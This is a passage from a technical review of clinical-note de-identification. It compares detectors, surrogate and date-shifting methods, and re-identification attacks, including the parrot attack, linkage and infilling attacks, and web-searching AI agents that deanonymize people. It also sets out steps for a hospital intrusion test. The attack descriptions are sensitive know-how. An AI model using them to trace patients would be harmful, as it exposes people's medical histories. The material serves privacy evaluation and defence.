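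*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) scored all three kinds of detector on the same notes, which came from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data and had false identifiers in place of the real ones. The local language model was a version of Gemma 4 that runs on a single graphics card.

| Detector | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
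|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Local language model with simple rules | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| The same, plus another trained tagger | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |

No type of detector performs best on every set of notes. The rule-based deid does very well on the nursing notes partly because its developers used those notes to build it, and its default settings include lists of names and places from them. Stanford/Penn's poor result on the discharge summaries comes almost entirely from names that Burkin had to invent where MIMIC's underscores didn't show what they had replaced. It found 41% of those names and over 99% of everything else. Burkin also wrote the language-model tool and tuned it on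 other notes from the same collections, while the other tools ran untuned.

A trained tagger can match or beat a much larger model if the hospital has notes with the identifiers already marked to train it on. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained taggers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,000 MIMIC discharge summaries. The taggers reached 99% recall and 99% precision on similar notes. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and was given only written instructions, reached 97% recall and 75% precision. BERT processed about 2,000 words a second and Llama about 10.

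A model has to be fast enough for a hospital to run it on a whole archive. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues in Antwerp timed both kinds of model on 300 Dutch hospital notes in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026). A local language model with eight billion parameters took over three hours, and their small tagger took 18 seconds on the same graphics card. At those rates, MIMIC's 331,794 discharge summaries would take the language model about five months and the tagger less than six hours. Better software narrows the gap. Burkin's larger model took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, or about a month for all of MIMIC.

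Hosted models avoid the hardware problem, but they can be expensive, and the hospital has to send identifiable notes to another company under contract. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SHIELD* that one pass of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash over Stanford's 158 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of clinical text would cost about $694,000. They instead had Gemini label some 13,000 notes and trained a small local tagger on those labels. Averaged over nine kinds of identifier, the tagger's recall was 0.81 and Gemini's was 0.90, so the tagger's average miss rate was nearly twice as high.

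### Combining detectors

The usual way to raise recall is to combine detectors and remove anything that any of them flags. In Burkin's development tests, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and a trained tagger alone found 87.0%, but together they found 98.7%. The tagger helped mainly with place names, catching 19 of the 23 that the language model missed. Precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1% for the pair.

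Asking the language model to review the list and remove mistakes can win back some of that precision, but in Burkin's tests this worked only when the model reviewed just the tagger's findings and couldn't reject places or organisations. Precision then rose by 12 points, with two of 844 identifiers lost. When Burkin let the model review its own findings, it threw away about a quarter of the true identifiers. More elaborate arrangements may not help. At Texas Children's Hospital, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tried 14 combinations of models that checked or voted on each other's work, and none had a better overall score than one model with good instructions.

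### What goes wrong at a new hospital

Good instructions have to be tailored to the local setting. Palacios and colleagues used 100 notes from the hospital's child cancer service, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, given instructions based on the 18 HIPAA categories, found 96% of them. Stanford's TiDE, which combines a tagger with rules, found 76% without the list of known patient details that it normally uses.

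Of the 211 identifiers that Claude missed in one run, 61 were local, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH", a building called Mark Wallace Tower and staff pager numbers. A model following only the general instructions would have no reason to treat "TCH" as identifying. But in a children's cancer service, the hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date may be enough to identify one child. When the researchers added four local categories to the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61 but also deleted more medical text. They then added examples of text to keep, which recovered part of the lost precision.

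Many of the remaining apparent errors were correct removals. The scoring had counted 414 items as errors because the models had removed them but the human annotators had not marked them. An expert reviewed 49 of these, and all were real identifiers, including operating-room codes and campus names. The team then re-marked the ten notes with the most disagreements and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, recall with the general instructions fell from 97% to 85%, although the model's output had not changed. Recall with the local instructions was 98%.

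The gain is probably smaller on other notes, because the researchers wrote the local instructions after studying errors in these same notes and chose the ten notes where the disagreements were greatest. But the result casts doubt on every recall figure in this section, since each one measures a tool against human labels that may be incomplete.

Tools trained on one hospital's notes also learn how that hospital writes, and they miss more identifiers in notes from elsewhere. The small tagger that Posada and colleagues trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names there, but only 39% in i2b2, an older public dataset from other institutions. In Belgium, the Antwerp tagger found 98.9% of identifying text in its own hospital's notes and 87.0% in notes from a general practice. A second tagger, which Hellemans and colleagues trained entirely on artificial notes with deliberately varied formats,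 found less at the hospital (96.1%) but more at the practice (90.3%). The local language model had the largest drop of the three, from 84.2% to 60.8%, so its general knowledge did not prevent the decline.

Retraining a de-identification tool on local notes can improve its recall for one kind of identifier but reduce it for another. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested nine tools on 3,650 records from Oxford's hospitals. One of them, AnonCAT, found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the format of internal extensions and pagers. After training on 365 local examples, it found 99%, but its recall for names dropped from 98% to 79%. A hospital that adapts a tool should therefore retest it on every kind of identifier, including those it handled well before.

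### How many notes come out clean

A high recall can still leave many notes with something in them. Suppose a detector has 99% recall, each note contains ten identifiers, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that a whole note comes out clean is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

Of 100,000 notes, about 90,400 are clean and about 9,600 still contain at least one identifier. Ruth's note is close to this example, with nine identifying details if the hospital counts her doctor's name and the month of the ferry accident. For a patient with 14 notes, the average in the family-medicine records that Ronaghi and colleagues used, the chance that all are clean is about 24% (0.904^14). The detector would need 99.9% recall to reduce the number of affected notes to 1,000.

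In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) report results that can be compared with the formula. They trained a local language model, Mistral 7B, to remove identifiers from nurses' notes from the emergency department in Bordeaux. It scored 0.967 on F1, which combines recall and precision. Of the 3,000 test notes, 935 contained identifiers, about two each, and the model fully cleaned 93.3% of those. If its recall was also about 97%, the formula predicts almost exactly that percentage. However, misses can't cluster much in notes with only about two identifiers each.

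Missed identifiers cluster in longer records, because whatever makes a detector miss one usually affects others nearby. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it each time it appears, and clinicians copy text from note to note, which can repeat the surname. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) also found in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* that the F1 of three tools fell by 5 to 25% as notes got longer.

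Missed identifiers affect fewer notes when they are clustered. In the example above, the detector misses 10,000 of a million identifiers. If these fall five to a note, they affect 2,000 notes instead of 9,600. But the patients in those notes bear all of the risk, and some of them are easy to predict. Zambare and colleagues took taggers trained on American identifiers and tested them on notes with names, addresses and phone numbers from other countries. BERT's recall fell from 99% to 80% with Mandarin identifiers and 75% with Bengali ones. At 75% recall, the formula gives only a 6% chance that the tagger will catch every identifier in a note that has ten. Adding identifiers of all these kinds to the training notes raised recall above 99% for every group.

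For the same reason, a second detector adds less than one might expect. In the Texas notes, the four best language models all missed the same items in about a fifth of cases, mostly partial dates and local identifiers.

### Placeholders, surrogates and shifted dates

After detecting the identifiers, the hospital chooses what to replace them with. Placeholders are simple and make it obvious that something is missing. Surrogates keep the note readable. Here is Ruth's note with surrogates and shifted dates in bold.

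> **Helen Marsh**, record no. **6038215**, **7 Quarry Lane**, ZIP **02467**. Female, born **15 February 1950**. Presented **7 January 2023** with breathlessness and swollen ankles. 72-year-old retired cello teacher, living alone since her husband died in the **September/October** ferry accident. History of depression, takes sertraline. Heart failure with ejection fraction 35%. Lost 4 kg on intravenous furosemide. Discharged home **13 January** on furosemide 40 mg daily, continuing sertraline. Follow-up with **Dr Paul Renner** in two weeks.

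The software has moved every date back 392 days. The stay still lasts six days and the patient is still 72, so a researcher can study how long patients stay and how soon they return. Where the doctor wrote only "October", the software shifts the whole month, giving a range of 4 September to 4 October. Hellemans and colleagues use this method to avoid inventing an exact date.

The software must shift all of one patient's dates by the same amount, and different patients' dates by different amounts. If it shifts each date separately, a patient's discharge date may fall before their admission date. Das, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested date shifting on 400 documents about 50 patients in *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach*. Independent random shifts preserved the interval between events in 12% of cases. Their method, which keeps one offset per patient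 and checks the result for contradictions, preserved it in 98%.

Names need the same care, because a doctor who appears as "Jon Smith" and "J Smith" can be given two different surrogates, which breaks the link between a patient and the doctor who treats them. Das and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health, tested the company's own system. A language model that chose surrogates from instructions alone was consistent for 62% of mentions, compared with 92.5% with a stored map of people and their relationships.

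Shifting fails when the software doesn't recognise a date's format or finds only part of the date. Using their own detector, Hellemans and colleagues found that it failed for 3.4% of dates and ages in hospital notes and 6.0% in general-practice notes. Even a correct shift gives only partial protection. In Antwerp, staff wrote 91% of notes on weekdays, so an attacker can rule out any offset that would put most of a patient's notes at weekends. The researchers recommend offsets of more than a year in either direction. In Ruth's case, someone who finds the ferry accident in a newspaper can estimate the offset from that report alone. The next section covers tracing patients through such details.

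### Hiding in plain sight, and the parrot attack

Surrogates may also help hide names that the detector misses. If it misses one mention of "Calloway", the name is obviously real in a note full of [NAME] labels, but a reader can't easily pick it out among surrogates such as "Helen Marsh" and "Paul Renner". David Carrell and colleagues proposed this defence in 2013 and called it hiding in plain sight.

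Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues later attacked their own method, hiding in plain sight, which replaces detected identifiers with realistic surrogates, in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (2019). In their parrot attack, the attacker obtains the released notes and imitates the hospital's process by marking everything that looks like an identifier in half of the notes, training a tagger on those marks and running it on the other half. The attacker's tagger tends to find the surrogates, because they replaced identifiers that the hospital's tagger had caught, and to miss the leaked names that the hospital's tagger had also missed. Names that a person can see but the attacker's tagger missed are therefore likely to be real.

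The researchers tried this attack on 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, which contained 310 leaked identifiers. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of them (68%) but also mistook 191 surrogates for real identifiers, so about half of the guesses were right. Hiding in plain sight still slows an attacker down, since a third of the leaks stayed hidden and every guess needs checking. But it doesn't make a weak detector safe, and a hospital shouldn't count a leaked name as protected just because false names surround it.

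### Fifteen detectors on four collections of text

Most evaluations measure detection, usefulness or attacks separately. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, measured all three on the same documents. They ran 15 detectors, eight of them large language models, on German discharge letters, court judgments, Enron e-mails, and a mixed collection of news and other writing in English, Chinese and Arabic. They then compared the original, surrogate and placeholder versions of each text.

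They recommend a union of 13 detectors, which excludes two slow language models that added nothing. The table gives the union's recall for people's names and its specificity, the share of ordinary words it left unchanged.

| Collection | Recall for people | Specificity | Documents that still name someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| German discharge letters | 0.9998 | 0.8686 | 1 of 400 |
| Court judgments | 0.9958 | 0.8504 | 47 of 1,268 |
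| News and other writing | 0.9352 | 0.9318 | 790 of 5,994 |
| E-mails | 0.9906 | 0.6235 | 1.6% |

In the discharge letters, the union missed one of 2,800 names but replaced about one in eight ordinary words. When Maier and colleagues counted every kind of identifier they had tried to remove, they found at least one remaining in 9.5% of the letters and for 13.3% of the patients. The Italian regulator cited IQVIA's database for residual identifiers in about 0.3% of patients, so it might not accept even this union.

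A hospital can keep some of those ordinary words. The best union of three detectors found 99.2% of the identifiers that needed replacing in the letters and left 96.7% of other words unchanged, but it took almost a minute per letter. A faster set of three took a third of a second per letter and found 89.5% of the identifiers.

To measure usefulness, the researchers tested existing models on all three versions without retraining them. In one task, extracting medications, the model scored 0.371 on the original letters. It scored 0.364 when the software replaced only what a majority of the 15 detectors had flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the software replaced everything that any detector had flagged, the score fell to 0.346, a small but statistically significant loss. The model was poor at this task even on the original letters, so a better one might lose more or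 less.

The second task was identifying which section of a letter a passage came from. The original score of 0.749 fell by 0.072 with surrogates and by 0.038 with placeholders, perhaps because wrongly inserted names mislead a model more than a neutral label does. Surrogates were far better for the third task, finding names, but only because the name-finding model does not treat [PERSON] as a name. The choice between surrogates and placeholders therefore depends on how the hospital will use the notes.

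Maier and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden identities. Stable surrogates can help an attacker, because every "Helen Marsh" in the release is the same woman. In a frequency attack, the attacker matches the most common surrogates to the most common real names. With a public list of name frequencies, this attack recovered no hidden identities in any of the four collections. The only names it got right were ones that the detectors had missed, which were still in the text. Even with the true frequencies, it matched at most one person per collection.

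The linkage attack in this experiment compared the words around a surrogate with the words around known people in other documents. In the original e-mails, it ranked the right person first in 72% of attempts. After replacement, it succeeded in 0.93% of attempts, or 3.94% if the attacker first trained a model on labelled examples. The trained attack's rate was 146 times better than chance among 3,697 people. When the researchers removed only the names that at least two detectors agreed on, the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5.09%, and the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816. Missed names were the main weakness against both the trained and untrained attacks.

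In a third test, a language model had to choose the right name for one mention from a list of ten. On court judgments, it was right 34% of the time with placeholders and 11% with surrogates, compared with 10% for random guessing. The judgments are public, so the model had probably seen them in training and could fill in a blank from memory, while a false name misled it. But an attacker can undo this protection by replacing the surrogates with [PERSON], which reproduces the placeholder version exactly.

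The attack results for the discharge letters are much weaker evidence than they look. Without training, the linkage attack identified nobody. With training, it was right in 0.71% of 138 attempts, about as often as chance, but it had been right only 2.73% of the time even on the original letters. More than half of the people appear in a single letter, so the attack had no other letter to link them to, and discharge letters use much the same words about everyone. The names were also artificial, because the letters had already been de-identified and the researchers had to insert new ones. The software left the dates unchanged, and dates made up 85% of the identifying text. The 0.9998 figure therefore applies to names in notes that still show exactly when each patient was in hospital.

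### Medical details deleted by mistake

The number of wrongly deleted words doesn't show how much clinical information was lost. Aghakasiri and colleagues had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 wrong deletions from each of several tools and judge whether each one changed anything clinically relevant. They used 204 letters referring patients to arthritis specialists in Alberta and 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries.

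In the Alberta letters, 89 of Llama 3.3's 500 wrong deletions (18%) removed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 67 of those as serious. For two sets of older tools, the figures were 22 and 14. In the MIMIC summaries, about half of Llama's sampled errors were clinically relevant, a similar share to a BERT tagger's. For Deidentify, an older tool that combines a tagger with rules, 89% of sampled errors were clinically relevant.

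These percentages make Llama look worse than it was in Alberta, where it wrongly deleted about 2,400 words, compared with 29,600 for the older pair of tools with the lowest percentage. If the samples are typical, Llama removed around 430 clinically relevant words and the older pair around 830. Many of the older tools' errors were probably harmless deletions of doctors' and clinics' details, which the reference labels did not treat as identifiers. By the same calculation, Llama removed about 25,000 clinically relevant words in MIMIC, Deidentify 28,000 and the BERT tagger 9,000, or roughly 13, 14 and 4 per summary. The tagger had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on MIMIC.

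One earlier method for measuring this loss automatically predicts diagnosis codes from the note before and after cleaning and checks whether they match. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that its scores bore almost no relation to the physicians' judgments, partly because a note can lose a test result or a family history and keep the same codes. They then had a language model compare the two versions passage by passage. The model's scores agreed with the physicians' judgments fairly well on the Alberta letters (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect) and less well on MIMIC (0.40).

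Language models that rewrite notes can also add text. In the Oxford test, Kuo and colleagues found that small models from 2024 deleted diagnoses and inserted remarks about the task. One, Gemma 7B, invented an injury from the month before. GPT-4 did not do this, and newer models are much stronger, but a hospital can rule out the problem by not having the model rewrite the note. In Burkin's tool, the language model returns only a list of identifiers, and ordinary software finds each one in the note and replaces it. If the model lists something that isn't in the note, the software ignores it.

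### Accuracy of models trained on cleaned notes

The practical question for a developer is whether a model learns less from cleaned notes. The tests by Maier and colleagues can't show this, because they used models trained on other text. The best direct evidence comes from *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (2022), by Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of a Swedish BERT model on three versions of a large clinical collection: one unaltered, one with identifiers replaced by surrogates, and one with every sentence that contained an identifier removed. On six clinical tasks, the models trained on cleaned text did no worse than the model trained on the original.

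Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis extended this in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (2024) by also putting surrogates into the labelled notes used for fine-tuning. Across five tasks, they found minimal harm to performance from cleaning the fine-tuning notes and no deterioration from cleaning both the pre-training and fine-tuning data.

It makes sense that the loss of usefulness is small, because a model can learn to recognise heart failure without knowing the patient's name, and with enough notes it can learn about furosemide even if the software deletes some mentions. However, both studies come from one research group and use small models in one language. The result may also not hold for a model that depends on information that de-identification removes or distorts. For example, removing exact dates under Safe Harbor could hurt a model that predicts readmission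 within 30 days, though shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount would largely avoid this.

### Checking a sample by hand

Reviewers should read a sample of the de-identified notes before the hospital releases them or trains on them. If they read *n* notes and find no identifiers, they can be 95% confident that the true share of affected notes is below about 3/*n*. After a clean sample of 300, the rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 affected notes in 100,000. To lower that limit to 100 notes, they would need to read 3,000 and find no identifiers. An older study cited by Zambare and colleagues found that de-identifying a note by hand takes about 87 seconds. At that rate, 3,000 notes would take each reader about 73 hours.

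One reader isn't enough to find every identifier. In Oxford, every disagreement between the two clinicians who marked the records arose because one had missed an identifier. Two readers may also miss the same kind of identifier, as the annotators in Texas did with local codes. A hospital can run a different kind of detector over the cleaned notes and have people check whatever it flags.

A random sample is also bad at finding clusters of missed identifiers. If one small clinic wrote 50 of the 100,000 notes and the detector failed on all of them, a sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Reviewers should draw extra notes from each clinic and note type, and from patients whose names or addresses are unusual for the area. They should also report the results by patient as well as by identifier, because a regulator will want to know how many people are exposed.

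## Testing whether cleaned notes can be traced back to patients

Even if a detector finds every identifier in Ruth Calloway's note, someone may still be able to trace it to her. The version with surrogates still mentions the cello and the ferry accident, and an obituary that mentions both could lead a reader to her name.

Estimates of how often attacks on cleaned records succeed range from under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker already has.

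### What stays in a note after cleaning

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang and colleagues argue that removing identifiers breaks only one link between a note and a patient. Where and how people live also affect which illnesses they get and what they tell their doctors. In New York, for example, illness rates differ by neighbourhood, so a diagnosis is a weak clue to an address. Hobbies, jobs and family events can be much stronger clues.

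Few studies have examined how common such details are. Ford and colleagues describe one in which the Scottish research service DataLoch searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Some details, such as a divorce, would not identify a patient on their own. The risk of identification varied with age and rose when a patient had several records.

Ordinary medical facts, when combined, can also narrow the possible matches to a few patients. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated a clinician who describes a patient to a chatbot a little at a time. They revealed up to 11 facts about each of 5,000 artificial patients and counted how many of 133,262 artificial records still matched. None of the facts was on the Safe Harbor list. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than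 five records, and 64.6% matched only their own. It typically took seven facts to get below five matching records, or four if the rarest facts came first.

The same thing can happen when an attacker combines one patient's notes. But these were coded records, not notes, and the group sizes depend on how many people are searched. In a population of ten million with the same mix of patients, each set of facts would fit about 75 times as many people.

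### Predicting the missing details

Jiang and colleagues tested an attack on real notes. They collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone and cleaned them with Philter, one of the rule-based tools that Burkin tested. They then trained small BERT models to predict six facts about each patient or note:

- the patient's sex
- the patient's borough (one of New York's five, or "other")
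- the year of the note
- the month of the note
- whether the patient's area had above-median or below-median income
- whether the patient had public or private insurance

The test set had about 17,000 patients. The models beat random guessing on all six facts, even when trained on only 1,000 examples. They predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time but predicted the month only slightly better than chance. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the borough from different versions of the record.

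| What the model could read | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50% |
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57% |
| Cleaned note | 78.35% |
| Note with identifiers | 82.78% |

The cleaned notes were almost as useful as the originals for this task. Jiang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. A name can identify a person while revealing little about where they live, so testing borough prediction does little to measure the benefit of removing names. Philter may also have left some place names in the notes, and the researchers do not report checking for them. Leftover place names are less likely to explain the diagnosis-only result, but that result was only a little better than guessing.

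The next step was to find the patient. The attacker searches a patient database for everyone who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is

$$P_{\text{reid}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

where $P_G$ is the chance that the group contains the right patient and $|\Omega|$ is the number of people in the group. Suppose the predictions produce a group of 50 people, and such groups contain the right patient 10% of the time. The chance of picking the right person is 0.10 × 1/50, or 0.2%. The attacker could accept two boroughs instead of one, which might raise the first number to 15%. But if the group grows to 100 people, the overall chance falls to 0.15%.

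Jiang and colleagues varied how many values to accept for each fact and tried every combination. The best combination had a 0.34% chance of success, about 1 in 294. Guessing the most common values instead of using the models had at best a 0.0091% chance, about 1 in 11,000. The cleaned notes therefore made the attack about 37 times as likely to succeed, although it still failed more than 99% of the time.

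### Whether 0.34% applies to a whole country

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and say that accepting such a risk would expose over 800,000 people. (The multiplication gives about 945,000.) Their experiment does not support this estimate, because they assumed the attacker holds the full patient database.

That is a demanding assumption, because an attacker would need something close to the hospital's own records to match on all six facts. A voter list might help with sex and borough, but it does not show when someone saw a doctor or how they paid.

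The success rate also depends on how many people the attacker has to search through. In a database of all 170,283 patients in the study, a success rate of 0.34% means the attacker would correctly identify about 580 of them. If the attacker had to search ten such databases at once, with the same mix of patients in each, every matching group would be ten times larger and the success rate would fall to 0.034%. The expected number of successes would still be about 580, because there would be ten times as many patients to identify.

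In a single pool of 278 million people with the same mix, the rate would be about 0.0002%. It would stay at 0.34% only if the attacker knew which hospital each note came from and had a complete patient list for each of about 1,600 hospital systems of this size. The real national figure could be anywhere between these two rates, since notes often contain clues to the city or hospital.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. A real attacker would not pick randomly from a group if the note mentioned a ferry accident, and could use a far stronger model than BERT. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative for reasons like these. But they also gave the attacker the whole database, which raises the estimate, so the true risk could be higher or lower than 0.34%. That figure is also an average, and Ruth's risk is far higher than that of a patient with a routine illness and no unusual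 details.

### Giving the attacker more to work with

An earlier experiment had a much higher success rate. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) used notes from heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Even after the best of three de-identification tools had masked over 20% of the text, the attack matched 9% of notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

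The attack used two small language models trained together. One converted each cleaned note into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for each patient's profile. Training made the numbers for a note similar to those for the right profile, so the attacker could match a new note to the profile with the most similar numbers. The training requires thousands of notes cleaned with the same tool and already paired with the right patients. A hospital can supply these for a test, but few outsiders could get them.

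The choice of notes also had a large effect. The profiles contained details from the notes' headers, such as birth date, address and record number. When Morris and colleagues used the first note on file for each patient, the attack was right only 5% of the time, even before masking. Choosing notes with more header details raised this to 16%. They then gave the model four times as much of each note and chose notes with many header details in that longer passage. Accuracy on the training notes rose to 90.28%.

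The 9% figure therefore comes from notes the researchers chose because they were full of identifying details. It is even higher than the 5% for the unmasked first notes on file, although the model read less of those. The rate for a hospital's ordinary notes could be much lower.

The figure also doesn't show what happens when every identifier is removed. About half of the correct matches under heavy masking depended on quasi-identifiers. For example, one patient was the only person in the database with a particular combination of age, sex and city. Some of the other matches may have depended on identifiers that the tool missed.

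A failed match doesn't prove that a note is safe. With light masking, the attack chose the wrong patient for 10 to 30% of notes, but about half of those notes still showed highly identifying details, such as an address, a birth date or a record number, that a human reader could easily have used to identify the patient.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, varied the attacker's knowledge. Their attack searches a collection of background documents for passages related to a masked document. A language model then uses those passages to fill in the blanks one at a time. The table shows how often their smaller model recovered the exact missing text.

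| What the attacker has | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the masked document | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General background documents | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| Originals of other documents too | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| The original of this document as well | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

The biographies and the European Court of Human Rights rulings were real, but a language model wrote all 298 clinical notes from simulated records of 85 patients. Before filling in any blanks, the attack ranked the right patient among its top ten guesses for 57% of these notes, compared with about 12% by chance. Charpentier and Lison suspect that generating the notes this way left clues in them. The clinical results are therefore weak evidence about real hospital notes.

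The last row of the table is also less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who already has the original note would learn little from the cleaned one. The rows in which the attacker has only other documents are more relevant.

A stronger model does not fully make up for poor background information. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) repeated the attack on court rulings with a model that reasons before it answers. With general background documents, its best result was 15.3%, compared with 14.5% for a similar model without reasoning. With the original rulings available, the figures were 57.2% and 48.7%. Both models had only four billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

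### Attackers who can search the web

The experiments so far gave the attacker a fixed set of documents or profiles. AI agents can now look for outside information themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that search the web and link anonymous online profiles to real people.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested agents on 822 artificial interviews about people's work, each based on public web pages about a real person. The five best of 15 setups named the right person 47 to 48% of the time. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews in which agents had identified the person. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

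These rates would probably be much lower for most patients. Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. In a separate collection of 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Most people with heart failure have no public page that describes their illness. The patients most exposed to this attack are those whose lives have been in the news, like Ruth, and those who discuss a rare disease online, like the Facebook users in CNIL's IQVIA case.

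Agents also weaken one of the reassurances in the review by Ford and colleagues, that an intruder can use unusual details to identify only one person at a time. An agent still has to investigate each note separately, but it can work through thousands without a person reading any of them. The attacker can then keep only the names that the agent is confident about. In six of Wen and Li's setups, 18 to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of the high-confidence ones.

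### How secure environments change the risk

All of these attackers already have the notes. Ford and colleagues reply that the risk also depends on who can access the notes, what those people already know and how the data are protected. They recommend keeping clinical text in a secure data environment, which they compare to a reference library. Researchers can work on the notes there but cannot take them away.

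To get access, researchers need training, an approved project and an employer who signs an agreement. They see only the data their project needs. The environment can stop them from bringing in other datasets, such as a voter list to match to the notes, and staff check their results before release. A researcher who tried to identify a patient could also lose access and would usually have little to gain.

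Ford and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real among the surrogates, and that the attacker can access the notes. If these were 2%, 5% and 1 in 1,000, the risk would be one in a million. The review puts the first at roughly 1 to 3% and the other two close to zero.

This calculation leaves out one of the review's own routes to re-identification, a unique event in the text. If the software removed every identifier from Ruth's note, the formula would give a risk of zero even though the note would still mention the ferry accident. The estimated chance of recognising a missed identifier also looks too low, given how many the parrot attack exposed.

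Ford and colleagues also point to the lack of known re-identification cases. An earlier review found six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard, and its success rate was 0.013%. This record is somewhat reassuring, but someone who secretly identifies a neighbour is unlikely to publish the result, and the published attacks predate AI agents.

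People with legitimate access are harder to guard against because they may already know a patient. In *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026) simulated such an attack on coded records of 1.9 million patients from the Paris public hospitals. The attacker knew the target's sex, birth date, hospitals, dates of stay and any date of death. Without protections, the attacker could identify 94% of patients.

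They then tried different ways of shifting dates and limiting which patients a researcher could see. For a patient chosen at random from the whole database, the median success rate was 0.9%, mainly because that patient was usually not in the group the researcher could see. If the attacker knew the patient was in the group, the median was 99%. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount, as the previous section recommends for keeping notes useful, only slightly changed how many records were unique.

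A hospital can reduce this risk by giving researchers notes from only a random sample of the patients eligible for a study. A researcher who knows that Ruth has heart failure then can't be sure that her notes are included. Sampling won't help if her note is included and the researcher recognises the story about the ferry.

The protections of a secure environment also may not apply once a trained model leaves it. The model's users may not have been vetted, and they can combine its answers with any outside information. Staff can check a table of results for small groups of patients, but they can't tell whether Ruth's history is in a model by inspecting its billions of parameters. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack on a model trained to assign diagnosis codes to de-identified notes. The attack distinguished notes in the training data from other notes with an AUROC of 0.79. Before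 releasing a model from a secure environment, a hospital needs to test the model as well as the notes.

### How to run an intrusion test

In an intrusion test, a hospital asks people or software to identify patients from its cleaned notes, then checks the answers against the real identities. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends a "motivated intruder" test as a starting point in its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which has been under review since June 2025. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the test assumes a reasonably competent person who can use the internet and ask people who know the patient.

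1. Define the attackers. Include at least an outsider with web search and an insider who knows some patients. If the notes will stay in a secure environment, give the insider the same access as an approved researcher. If the hospital plans to publish the notes, assume that anyone can try.

2. Decide what outside data each attacker can use. This might include news reports, obituaries, social media, voter lists and a friend's knowledge of hospital dates. Test a leaked patient database separately, because its results apply only to an attacker who has one. Searches need care too, since a query about a cello teacher with heart failure could reveal Ruth's diagnosis to the search company. Testers should leave medical details out of web queries unless the hospital has approved a safe way to use them.

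3. Set the candidate pool, which is everyone the attacker has to consider. It could be the patients of one clinic, everyone the hospital treated that year or the population of the city. Report the size of the pool with every success rate, and repeat the test with a larger pool if the attacker might not know where the notes came from.

4. Choose the notes. Draw a random sample of patients to estimate the overall risk, and give the attackers all of each patient's notes that the hospital plans to release. Test notes with many header details separately. If an attack needs training, use different patients for the training and the test.

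5. Set the baselines. Calculate how often a random guess from the pool would be right, and how often an attacker would succeed by guessing the most common characteristics. Then run the same attack on the original notes. If it fails on those too, as the linkage attack by Maier and colleagues mostly did on German discharge letters, its failure on the cleaned notes says little about their safety. Also include some patients who are not in the pool, to see how often the attacker names the wrong person with confidence.

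6. Report results for high-risk patients separately. These include patients with rare diseases, unusual life events or many notes, and the very old. In the Paris data, records of patients aged 90 and over were 29% more likely than average to be unique, while those of children under 15 were 54% less likely. Suppose attackers identify 4 of 2,000 randomly chosen patients and 9 of 300 with rare diseases. The overall rate is only 0.2%, but the rate for the second group is 3%.

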